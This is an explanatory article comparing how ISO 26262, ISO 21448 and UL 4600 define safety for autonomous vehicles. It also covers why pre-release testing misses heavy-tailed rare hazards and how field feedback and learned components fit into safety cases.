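# How safety standards for autonomous products use field feedback to handle rare events, changing environments and learned components

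## What the main safety standards mean by safe, and when they expect it

An autonomous product is a machine that operates without a human supervising it from moment to moment. Driverless cars are the best-known kind; UL's *Intent and key principles*, a short guide to the standard UL 4600, adds small drones and machines for mining and farming. In a road vehicle, the automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within set conditions. Safety standards for vehicle electronics predate the ADS and were developed for cars with a human driver, who could brake when a component failed and judge whether the weather was fit for driving.

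ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are now the three most important safety standards for autonomous road vehicles. They use "safe" in somewhat different senses. They also differ on whether a maker should have made the product safe by the day of release or should expect to keep correcting it for as long as it is in use. Field feedback, the information that comes back from products on the road, is a safeguard against mistakes under the first view and part of the argument that the product is safe under the second.

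Much of an ADS consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data (machine learning) rather than from written rules. Such a component contains no definition of a pedestrian that an engineer could read and check. For example, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that a system trained on data with too few people in yellow clothing might not recognise a construction worker in yellow who is directing traffic, or might not detect a person there at all.

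The road is also an open world, an environment that changes over time and whose objects and events nobody can list in advance. Makers narrow the problem by choosing an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they intend the system to operate, such as places, weather and road types. An ODD might include the streets of one city and exclude snow. With older machines, it was often enough to write such a limit in a manual, because a pilot or driver was there to follow it. Koopman and Widen point out that an autonomous product has to enforce the limit itself. It must refuse a trip that would leave the ODD, and it must do something acceptably safe when an unexpected cloudburst puts it outside the ODD.

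### Consensus standards and safety cases

All three documents are consensus standards, which means that a committee of interested parties drafts the text, considers comments and votes. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works through committees on which national standards bodies have seats. UL 4600 comes from Underwriters Laboratories, a US non-profit organisation whose standards arm now goes by the name UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE). ULSE's *ANSI Accredited Procedures* (2025) reserve the label "ANSI/UL Standard" for a document that a technical committee has developed under consensus principles, and they provide for written appeals against what the committee did or failed to do. (ANSI is the American National Standards Institute, under whose auspices the standard appears.)

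Unlike a law, a consensus standard is binding only when a statute, a regulator or a contract refers to it. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards are law, despite their name. Koopman and Widen describe them as specific tests of specific features, mostly features of conventional vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces them, can also require a recall when it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It typically looks for a pattern of losses that it can tie to a defect. The ISO standards also refer to unreasonable risk, in almost the same words, but they call for the maker to reason about risk before any losses occur.

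That reasoning takes the form of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for its use. In slides for a mine-safety partnership, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) match each part of a safety case to a question: claims to "What does safe mean?", arguments to "Why do we think it's safe?" and evidence to "Where's the data?" *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) discusses one claim from the voting draft of UL 4600, that the vehicle's perception of its surroundings performs acceptably. The maker must support this claim with at least two measurements, the rates at which the system misses real objects and reports objects that are not there. The maker may add other measurements and can choose how to run the tests.

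### Three chains of definitions

Each standard defines "safe" through a chain of terms, and the standards differ in the later terms rather than in the word "safe" itself. The condensed definitions below follow Koopman and Widen's comparison.

| Term | ISO 26262 (2018) | ISO 21448 (2022) | UL 4600 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Absence of unreasonable risk | The same, applied to risk from functional insufficiencies | Acceptable risk for the whole item after mitigation, as the safety case defines it |
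| Risk | Probability of harm combined with its severity | The same | Probability of a loss combined with its severity |
| Harm or loss | Physical injury or damage to persons | The same | Injury or death of people or animals, damage to property or the environment |
| Where danger comes from | Malfunctioning behaviour, judged against the design intent | Hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, with or without a trigger in its surroundings, although nothing has broken | Anything that affects the item's safety, including roads, services and support processes |

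The ISO standards define unreasonable risk as risk that people would judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition leaves open how a maker should find out what society considers unacceptable.

If a connector corrodes and a robotaxi's forward-facing camera stops sending images, the vehicle no longer works as its designers intended. This is a malfunction, so ISO 26262 applies. Under that standard, engineers list the hazards, in this case a collision with something the car can no longer detect. They rate each hazard by how severe the injuries would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where those injuries could happen, and how likely it is that the driver could prevent them. Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, the strictest, which sets how much rigour the countermeasures need. One countermeasure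 might be a check that detects the camera failure and stops the car.

The third scale, controllability, fits badly when there is no driver, and Koopman and Widen call it potentially problematic for uncrewed vehicles. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tries to fix this with new measures, including predictability, which is how well other road users can interpret and anticipate the vehicle's motion. A second limitation is that each hazard is assessed separately. Industry practice is to deem the system safe if no single hazard presents an unreasonable risk, and the standard does not explicitly require an assessment of the combined risk.

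Now suppose that the camera works, but glare from a low sun washes out a pedestrian on a crossing and the car does not brake. Every part has met its specification, so there is no malfunction to analyse. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), a draft for the next edition of ISO 26262, states that it "does not address the nominal performance" of electronic systems. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), was written for this case. Its introduction explains that the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it.

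The later standard calls the trouble with the sun a functional insufficiency, meaning a gap in the specification or a limit of performance that can cause harm although nothing has broken. Low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. The specification was insufficient if it didn't require the car to cope with glare. If it did require this and the camera cannot manage it, the performance was insufficient. ISO accepts that either could be called a systematic fault, but treats functional insufficiencies separately because they need different measures. A maker might add a sensor that glare does not affect, or restrict the function so that the car avoids certain roads at dusk. The introduction describes such insufficiencies as particularly relevant to machine learning, and the standard explicitly covers those of algorithms that use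 artificial intelligence.

In the third case, the robotaxi meets a situation it cannot interpret and stops in its lane to avoid a crash. A fire engine behind it cannot pass. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74, according to Koopman and Widen. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents had hurt anyone, but they delayed crews and distracted them from the emergency.

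Neither ISO standard deals well with a car that delays a fire engine. The car did what its designers intended and hit nothing, and any harm happened several streets away. One could stretch the definitions to cover this case, since a person who dies in a fire because the engine came late has suffered physical harm. Koopman and Widen consider that reading and advise against relying on it, because a company that wants to comply at the lowest cost has every reason to choose the narrower one.

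UL 4600 gets closer, mainly because of how it defines the "item", the thing whose safety the maker has to argue. The scope text of the third edition (UL, 2023) extends the item beyond the vehicle to the infrastructure, services and support processes on which its safety depends, so a route planner running in a data centre is part of it. The situations in scope include a fire scene where hoses, burning debris and onlookers fill the street. Another of UL's examples, which applies directly to the stopped robotaxi, treats a stop as a source of risk that the maker has to justify. Even if the maker excludes snow from the ODD, unforecast snow may still fall during a trip. The maker therefore has to argue in the safety case that the car can end its trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow, and then, with evidence, that snow is rare enough in that place for the extra risk of such stops to be acceptable.

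Under UL 4600's definition, delay to an emergency crew is a loss only if it ends in injury or damage, which is one reason Koopman and Widen propose new definitions for all such standards. They also note how much latitude the existing definition of "safe" gives. It means whatever the safety case defines as acceptable risk, and the maker writes the safety case. UL places the question of what risk society will accept outside the standard's scope. A maker could therefore set a weak target and argue for it impeccably, and protection against that has to come from regulators, courts or an assessor willing to object.

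### The history and form of UL 4600

Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* traces UL 4600 to a talk on the state of driverless vehicles, which Mike Wagner of the safety firm Edge Case Research gave at a UL event on 26 April 2018. A month earlier, one of Uber's self-driving prototypes had struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle. After the talk, Deborah Prince, who managed standards programmes at Underwriters Laboratories, raised the idea of a standard with Wagner. His colleague Philip Koopman, also a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its lead technical contributor. The 31-member panel that approved the text included developers such as Aurora and Uber, an insurer, universities, the US Department of Transportation and the Center for Auto Safety. It voted after hundreds of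 outside comments. A draft nearly identical to the approved text, Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), is free to read.

The first edition appeared on 1 April 2020. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that "we're standardizing the safety case", not the product. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on the structure of safety arguments for automated vehicles, quotes the standard's description of its contents as "assessment criteria to determine the acceptability of a safety case". Underwriters Laboratories (2020) announced that the standard had no pass/fail criteria for safety, set no acceptable level of risk, prescribed no technology and did not cover road testing.

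Those criteria filled 281 pages in the first edition. Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements", which are topics that the safety case has to consider. The standard grades them as mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended. Some are pitfalls, which warn of ways to go wrong. The prompts range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to detecting black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. One highly recommended prompt is adding up the total risk of the item, a step that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require.

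A team does not have to build something for every entry. Koopman told Mobility Engineering, "You only have to do the stuff that matters." But the team must show why the other entries do not matter, and leaving a topic out of the ODD is not enough. In UL's example, a maker excludes unpaved roads because they have no lane markings. Maps can keep the vehicle off those roads, but the safety case must also explain how the maker will quickly identify paved roads that have lost their markings during resurfacing and still carry traffic. UL also expects design teams to add to the lists whatever their own product and ODD call for.

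Human supervision is the largest subject the UL standard leaves out. Suppose a car that should never hand control to a passenger tries to do so with three seconds' warning. The standard covers the wrongful attempt, but not whether three seconds would have been enough or whether the passenger was fit to drive. Makers also get no credit under the standard for a remote operator's skill at the controls.

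Conformance to ANSI/UL 4600 requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessor. The assessor may be an employee of the company, though Koopman encourages firms to use an outsider. According to the unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, which Koopman maintains, the assessor primarily audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the substantive technical judgement is made in the self-assessment. The assessment report records how far the maker has met the requirements but keeps the contents of the safety case private. There is no certificate, and a company may conform without announcing it, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company conforms.

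The second edition appeared on 15 March 2022. UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* lists revised requirements for risk assessment, sensors, object tracking and safe entry to and exit from the vehicle. By then a separate panel had begun work on a standard for driverless trucks, but its members concluded that trucks and cars did not differ enough to need separate standards, and the two panels merged. The third edition, published on 17 March 2023, added trucks. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that it did so largely through new examples.

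In June 2026, ANSI's online store still listed the third edition of UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent, although the panel had planned to update the standard every year or two. Both ISO standards are under revision. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of ISO 26262 opened on 14 October 2026, and UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) had advised readers not to expect the finished edition before 2027. The second edition of ISO 21448, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), is further off, since it was a working draft when its study stage began on 3 July. Until the new editions appear, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 and the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 remain in use.

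### Safety at release, or safety over a lifetime

Of the main standards, ISO 26262 ties safety most firmly to release. Koopman and Widen write that in practice the industry presumes a vehicle is safe once it enters series production, and attributes any safety defect that emerges later to faulty development or manufacturing, which may lead to a recall. The standard also covers operation and service, and it allows a "proven in use" argument, in which a component's field record counts as evidence that engineers can reuse it. But under this approach, field data is treated as evidence of whether the maker's finished work was sound or flawed.

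ISO 21448 covers the period after release more fully. Clause 13, added in the 2022 edition, deals with the operation phase and sets out topics for observation in the field and a process for evaluating and resolving issues. ISO gives field monitoring as an example of a measure for this phase, alongside design and testing. The method is also iterative before release. Developers search for hazardous scenarios they did not know about, which make up one of the standard's four scenario areas, and shrink that area until no unreasonable risk remains.

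Koopman and Widen acknowledge that the standard allows for improvement after release. They object to its assumption that, when a release recommendation is made under Clause 12, the maker has already found and dealt with enough scenarios, objects and events for the remaining risk to be reasonable. Clause 13 is then about maintaining the level of risk that the maker believes it has reached. That belief may be wrong if hazards follow a heavy tail, meaning that many different hazards, each very rare, together make up a large share of the total risk.

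Under UL 4600, too, a maker must expect the risk to be acceptable at release, and may not put a vehicle on the road just to find out whether it is safe. Koopman and Widen read the standard as differing from the others in allowing for substantial uncertainty in that expectation. It therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measured quantities tied to the claims in the safety case. It also requires field engineering feedback, which means collecting data from products in use, finding the causes of problems, and correcting both the product and its safety case. Fratrik and Nneji say a maker should use the indicators to check whether the system is behaving safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether the field data looks as expected.

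Suppose the robotaxi's maker dealt with glare from the low sun before launch, but some months later the cars begin to miss pedestrians when sunlight reflects off wet tram rails. Nothing has malfunctioned under ISO 26262, but ISO 21448 requires the maker to evaluate and resolve the issue, most likely by changing the perception software or restricting where the cars drive. UL 4600 requires that correction too. It also requires the maker to repair the safety case's claim about glare, which has turned out to be false, and to check what else in the argument depended on it.

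Koopman helped to write UL 4600, so his comparison in its favour deserves some caution. However, *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) also finds the two older ISO standards insufficient for vehicles that drive themselves under at least some conditions, and treats UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 as complements to them. In practice a maker can use the standards together. The *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describe UL 4600 as an umbrella under which most teams will go on using ISO 26262 or a comparable standard for malfunctions, and UL 4600's scope text names both older ISO standards as possible contributors to the safety case. How much a maker then has to rely on feedback after release depends on how many of the rare hazards it can find beforehand, which is an empirical question.

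## Why testing before release misses rare hazards

The search for unknown hazardous scenarios under ISO 21448 works well when a few fairly common hazards cause most of the danger. If the danger is instead spread across many rare hazards (a heavy tail), the same effort before release can achieve almost nothing.

### The four scenario areas

In ISO 21448, a scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, such as a car approaching a crossing as a pedestrian steps off the kerb. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they make the vehicle behave hazardously. The examples in the table continue the case of the robotaxi and the low sun.

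| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a crossing in clear daylight, which the car handles | Area 2: the same crossing in low sun, where glare hides the pedestrian |
| Unknown | Area 4: a crossing in light fog, which nobody tested but the car would handle | Area 3: sunlight off wet tram rails, which hides the pedestrian and which nobody has thought of |

Developers first specify the function and its ODD, list the hazards, and work out which triggering conditions might expose a functional insufficiency. If the risk looks too high, they change the design or restrict the function, then repeat the analysis. Next, they test known scenarios before searching for unknown ones. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) describes searching by varying a scenario's parameters, systematically or at random,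 as one method. A tester might change the angle of the sun and the wetness of the road until the pedestrian near the tram rails vanishes from the camera image. That scenario moves from Area 3 to Area 2, and then to Area 1 once engineers fix the problem.

The cycle ends when the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion. ISO (2022) gives the example of one accident per a given number of kilometres, which the maker derives from traffic statistics. To argue that the product meets the criterion, the maker sets a validation target that it can check directly, such as an endurance run of a given length without hazardous behaviour. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) quotes a further condition from the standard, that no known scenario may lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users. (SOTIF stands for safety of the intended functionality, the subject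 of ISO 21448.) A car that its maker knows to pose an unreasonable risk to wheelchair users, for example, therefore fails even if its average accident rate is low enough.

Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, whereas risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how much harm it could do, so a smaller Area 3 does not necessarily mean less risk. The maker has to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and show by statistical testing that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. The standard leaves the maker a lot of freedom in how to do this. It suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but, as *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes, provides no metric for the number and probability of hazardous scenarios.

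### Finding and fixing hazards under a heavy tail

Suppose a test fleet meets hazard i at an average rate of pᵢ times per mile. Suppose also that encounters happen at random and independently of one another, and that engineers fix each hazard for good the first time the fleet meets it. The chance of driving n miles without meeting hazard i is then exp(−pᵢn). After n miles, the expected rate of encounters with hazards that the fleet has not yet seen is

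R(n) = Σ pᵢ exp(−pᵢn),

where the sum runs over all the hazards. Now take two fleets that both start out meeting a hazard once every 10,000 miles.

| | Ten-hazard fleet | 100,000-hazard fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each hazard | 1 in 100,000 miles | 1 in 1 billion miles |
| Total rate at the start | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| Hazards found in a million miles | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 |
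| Expected rate after a million miles | 4.5 in a billion miles | 1 in 10,010 miles |
| Miles needed to halve the rate | About 69,000 | About 693 million |

A million miles is ten times the average distance the ten-hazard fleet drives before meeting any given hazard, and fixing the hazards it meets cuts its expected incident rate by a factor of about 22,000. The 100,000-hazard fleet has about a hundred incidents over the same distance, nearly all with different causes. Its engineers make ten times as many fixes as the ten-hazard fleet's, but its expected incident rate falls by only 0.1 per cent.

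Testing would still reveal that the 100,000-hazard fleet was unsafe, because engineers who drove it for another 100,000 miles after all those fixes could expect about ten more incidents. At these incident rates, the heavy tail prevents engineers from making the cars safe by repairing whatever goes wrong. Fatal crashes are far rarer, and even measuring their rate takes an impractical number of miles.

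Philip Koopman's position paper "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", presented at a symposium on vehicle testing in June 2018, describes a level of safety at which further driving and fixing stops making much difference. In a summary, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he warned that a heavy tail of surprises could put acceptable safety out of reach of a "simplistic drive/fail/fix development process". That October, in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a set of slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gave the example of a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles, a billion miles of testing reveals each one about ten times. If there are 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing reveals about 1 per cent of them, and fixing those increases the distance between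 surprises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

Koopman's arithmetic is sound, but it applies only if real hazards follow a heavy-tailed distribution. He puts a question mark after this assumption in the title of one of his slides, "The Real World: Heavy Tail Distribution(?)".

### Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

A maker can use its own records to estimate the missing mass, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes as the total probability of everything absent from a sample. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces the method, called Good-Turing estimation, to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

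For a test fleet, the estimate is the number of hazard types seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven. The larger the share of types that have turned up only once, the more types are likely to be still unseen. In the formula above, the expected number of types that a fleet meets exactly once in n miles is Σ pᵢn exp(−pᵢn), and dividing this by n gives R(n), the rate that remains. The maker has to keep counting encounters with a hazard after fixing it, since otherwise no type would ever appear more than once.

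In a million miles, the 100,000-hazard fleet should meet about 99.9 hazard types exactly once. Dividing that count by a million gives an estimate of just under 1 in 10,000 miles, which matches the true remaining rate. The count would typically vary by about ten either way, so the estimate is good to within roughly 10 per cent. The ten-hazard fleet will most likely meet no hazard exactly once, which gives an estimate of zero when the true rate is 4.5 in a billion. If it met one hazard exactly once, the estimate would rise to one in a million. The method therefore detects a high remaining rate well, but it cannot prove that the rate is far below one in the number of miles driven.

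It also rests on several assumptions:

- The test miles are a random sample of the miles that the product will drive, and the rates stay constant. A fleet that tests in Phoenix learns little about what it has yet to meet in Boston.
- Encounters are independent. A power cut that confuses fifty cars at once is one event, although it appears in the log fifty times.
- Someone notices and records every encounter. If a car passes close to a cyclist whom it never detected, there may be no record.
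- Analysts can tell whether two incidents belong to the same type.

The last assumption causes the most trouble. Suppose the engineers of the 100,000-hazard fleet sort their incidents into ten broad families, such as "pedestrian not detected". Each family will have occurred about ten times and none exactly once, so the estimate drops to almost zero although the cars are no safer. If they instead treat every combination of street, weather and clothing as a separate type, every incident looks new. A sensible rule is to count incidents as one type when a single fix would deal with all of them, but the engineers may not know whether it would until they have tried it.

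Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show how strongly the result depends on such choices. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends Good-Turing estimation to cover states that appear too rarely in a dataset for a model to be reliable, as well as states that are missing from it. In recordings of two people wearing motion sensors, they counted 14 states when they distinguished only the activity, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of movement. With still finer distinctions, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples. They found about the same share in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. Both shares come from observed frequencies, which give no weight to states that never appeared, so they measure only how thinly the data covered the known states.

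*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to sort recorded highway scenarios into a preset number of categories. It then estimates how many recordings are needed to see every category at least once, with a chosen level of confidence. This is known as the coupon collector's problem. To allow for categories not yet seen, the method adds a hypothetical one with a probability that the analyst picks. Finer categories describe the traffic better but require more data. For the two fleets, the same mathematics gives an average of about 290,000 miles to encounter all ten hazards and about 12 billion miles to encounter all 100,000.

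There is little direct evidence of how heavy the tail is for robotaxis. The incidents Koopman and Widen collected are varied. One robotaxi tracked the front half of an articulated bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Others got stuck in wet concrete or dragged downed power lines along the street. But a list of striking cases doesn't include the miles driven, so it can't show how often such incidents occur. Some kinds of trouble on the list, such as interference with fire crews, happened dozens of times in one city, which makes them common hazards that testing and repair ought to remove.

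Better figures are available for conventional software. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) cite a study of large IBM systems by E. Adams, who found that over 60 per cent of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Having many rare faults does not necessarily mean having a heavy tail, because together they may still cause few failures. If 60 in every 100 faults are 5,000-year bugs and the other 40 are five-year bugs, the rare ones cause only about 0.15 per cent of the failures. A thousand 5,000-year bugs would cause as many failures as one five-year bug. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn against hunting rare bugs for their own sake, since fixing them may do little for safety. Koopman's argument concerns the opposite case, where rare faults are so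 numerous that together they cause most failures.

### Simulation and generated scenarios

One reply to Koopman is that developers can produce rare events in a simulator instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) sampled dangerous traffic behaviour more often than it occurs in reality and corrected for this when calculating the probability of an accident. They estimated that probability 2 to 20 times faster than with plain random sampling. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) described a processing chain that extracts safety-relevant highway scenarios from recordings and uses them to create synthetic critical ones, explicitly to reach the unknown hazardous area.

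Simulated testing is limited more by what the simulator reproduces than by computing power. Ten billion simulated miles would clear the 100,000-hazard fleet as thoroughly as a million real miles cleared the ten-hazard fleet, provided that the simulator contained all 100,000 hazards, produced each at about its true rate, and reproduced the way the car fails. Random variation can produce combinations that nobody had in mind, so Koopman's 2018 objection that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is a little too strong. But a simulator whose designers left out reflections will not show the sun reflecting off wet tram rails. Synthetic scenarios built from recordings are similarly limited, because they vary what the recordings contain.

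Zhao and colleagues also point out that scenario-based testing has no natural stopping point. A team may cover 100 per cent of its scenario catalogue and still not know the probability of a crash in the next random scenario, because coverage measures which scenarios the team has tested, not how often others occur. They propose weighting each scenario by its frequency in real operation, which turns test results into an estimate of risk. This requires good frequency data, and there is hardly any for the rarest scenarios. Choosing challenging scenarios does not guarantee a safer product either. In their models, scenario-based testing sometimes does better than accumulating miles and sometimes worse, depending on where the failures lie.

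Simulation is therefore strongest in Area 2 and at its edges, where developers know the factors that contribute to a hazard and need to find which combinations are dangerous. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman similarly expects training data from generative AI to help with some unusual combinations but probably not to be sufficient.

### Caution, redundancy and human help

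A driver who meets something strange usually slows down before working out what it is, so this response can work even for hazards that nobody has listed. Koopman describes once slowing because the scene felt wrong when he saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road. The dog was straining against a cable leash that he could not see, and driving between the person and the dog would have snagged the leash.

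General caution of this kind applies to every hazard, including those nobody has seen. If it made nine encounters in ten harmless, the 100,000-hazard fleet would go from a dangerous encounter every 10,000 miles to one every 100,000 miles, a far larger gain than it got from a million miles of finding and fixing hazards. This is the strongest of the replies, but the car has to detect when a situation is beyond its abilities, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be over-confident in these cases.

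Redundant sensors also protect against hazards that nobody has listed, even when the car cannot detect that anything is unusual. BMW used this approach for a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate it with three sensors that miss a pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times in 1,000 encounters. If the car brakes whenever at least two of the three detect someone, and if the sensors fail independently, it will fail to brake about once in 90,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops. But independence is a strong assumption because, as Werling and colleagues point out, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) can both struggle to tell a stationary object from the background. If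 a rare hazard defeats two sensors for the same reason, the car will not brake.

A cautious default protects against many rare hazards, but it also creates some. A car that cannot handle a situation normally tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. In one case that Koopman and Widen describe, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath. In another case, a concert overloaded the mobile phone network and a group of robotaxis became stranded on a street unrelated to the event. Because every car in the fleet has the same default, such hazards can appear in many places at once.

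Robotaxi operators also rely on remote assistants, who can help when a car has low confidence, for example by deciding whether a traffic light is red or how to get past an obstruction. Koopman regards this as the industry's tacit admission that it cannot train for every edge case, and thinks robotaxis are not currently viable for general use without it. Assistants can apply common sense to a situation that is new to the car. But they may need tens of seconds to understand it, which is fast enough for a blocked street but too slow when a child runs into the road.

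### Whether learned systems generalise

The formula for R(n) is based on separate hazards, so fixing one doesn't affect the others. With a learned component, one fix can remove many hazards. If training on a few hundred strangely dressed pedestrians teaches it to detect people in any clothing, then thousands of seemingly separate hazards came from one weakness, and the fleet with 100,000 hazards effectively had only ten.

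Werling and colleagues rely on the "sparsity of effects" principle that a few main factors and simple interactions drive most of a complex system's behaviour, and that most complicated interactions are negligible. They use test-track experiments to find the factors that matter for each hazard scenario, such as an object's size or the friction of the road. The principle is plausible for a car in a motorway traffic jam, where speeds are low and pedestrians are rare, but less plausible for a car in a city centre.

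The opposing argument is that hazards can come from combinations of subsystems or objects. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, gives the hypothetical example of a car with 100 subsystems, where any six can interact to cause a failure. There are about 1.2 billion such groups. Once the easy problems are fixed, each remaining one may have a different cause. Koopman compares two stop signs. If the sign is on a fixed pole and someone's hand is resting on it, the car should stop, wait and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must stay put until the worker turns the sign round. A system may be trained on plenty of people, poles and stop signs and still not learn the difference.

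*When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a learned driving model could tolerate before its planned path became unsafe. A single limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of the six scenarios, so the amount of noise the model could tolerate depended on what was happening on the road. Two disturbances with the same average error could also differ in risk if one caused a larger share of severe failures. These results cover one kind of model and a disturbance that the testers chose, but they are some evidence against assuming that good average performance carries over evenly to new cases.

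Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection, arguing that machine learning largely overlooks robustness to a future that differs in kind from the past. They say its main formalisms leave out what economists call Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign a probability. They also judged, in January 2025, that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) still often failed in unforeseen situations. If they are right about the formalisms, that is also a problem for the heavy-tail arithmetic, because a wholly new kind of hazard has no known pᵢ to put into the sum.

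A maker can measure how well a system generalises by counting new types of failure per mile after each round of training. If the system generalises well, each round should remove many hazards that the fleet has never met, and the rate of new failures should fall faster than the formula predicts. If it generalises badly, new failures will keep appearing at nearly the old rate. The maker has to count failures of the current software on roads it has not trained on, since a test set that resembles the training data will make any model appear to generalise well. Koopman suspects that some cases are worse than the formula assumes, because retraining on a known problem does not always fix it.

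### More miles and new hazards after release

A commercial fleet drives much further than a test fleet. If the fleet in the 100,000-hazard example drives a billion miles on public roads and its engineers fix every hazard it encounters, R(n) falls to 37 per cent of its initial value. After three billion miles, it falls to 5 per cent. Field feedback can therefore remove rare hazards that testing mostly missed. But the fleet would encounter about 63,000 of the hazards for the first time during the first billion miles, exposing the public to them.

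Whether that is tolerable depends on how many first encounters do harm. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, suggest a safety argument in which the maker monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar edge case can cause a loss. Responding to a near miss gives a lot of protection if many hazards are alike, but little if each is unique and turns up once in a billion miles. Koopman and colleagues add that such an argument must deal with correlated edge cases, as when one storm or power cut affects the whole fleet.

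The list of hazards also grows over time. Reichenbächer and colleagues report that makers are expected under ISO 21448 to reconsider their risk evaluation when assumptions about the environment or traffic rules change. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists checking the accuracy of the release-time risk estimate among the purposes of field monitoring. Werling and colleagues add that automated vehicles may themselves change the traffic. For instance, pedestrians might learn that robotaxis always yield and start stepping out in front of them.

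The model can be extended to include hazards that appear after release. Suppose the maker has fixed every hazard on the list, but ten new types then appear each year, and each lasts until the fleet has met it. In the long run, the fleet meets new types as fast as they appear, so it has ten first encounters a year, however rare each hazard is per mile. For a fleet that drives ten million miles a year, that is one first encounter per million miles. Better testing before release cannot lower this rate, because the hazards did not exist then.

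## Applying the standards to learned components

A first encounter with a new hazard makes a fleet safer only if engineers can find out what went wrong, correct it and show that the correction works. Safety engineers have well-established ways of doing this for conventional software. This is harder with learned components, because it is often unclear exactly what the component was supposed to do, and nobody can look up why it behaved as it did.

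### Requirements and design in a trained network

ISO 26262 organizes development as a V. On the way down, engineers break a safety goal for the vehicle into requirements for each system, then for the software, and finally for single software units, with a design at each level. On the way up, they test each level against its requirements. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists what the standard requires for software: written safety requirements, verification of the units and of the assembled software, and tests of the software as embedded in the vehicle. If a conventional car brakes too late, an engineer can trace the failed test to the line of code that sets the delay, and then to the requirement behind it.

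For a neural network that detects pedestrians, requirements can be traced only as far as the design. The network's behaviour depends on a very large number of weights that training sets automatically, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, call such models largely opaque and write that neither inspection nor formal methods can show whether a model fulfils its safety requirements.

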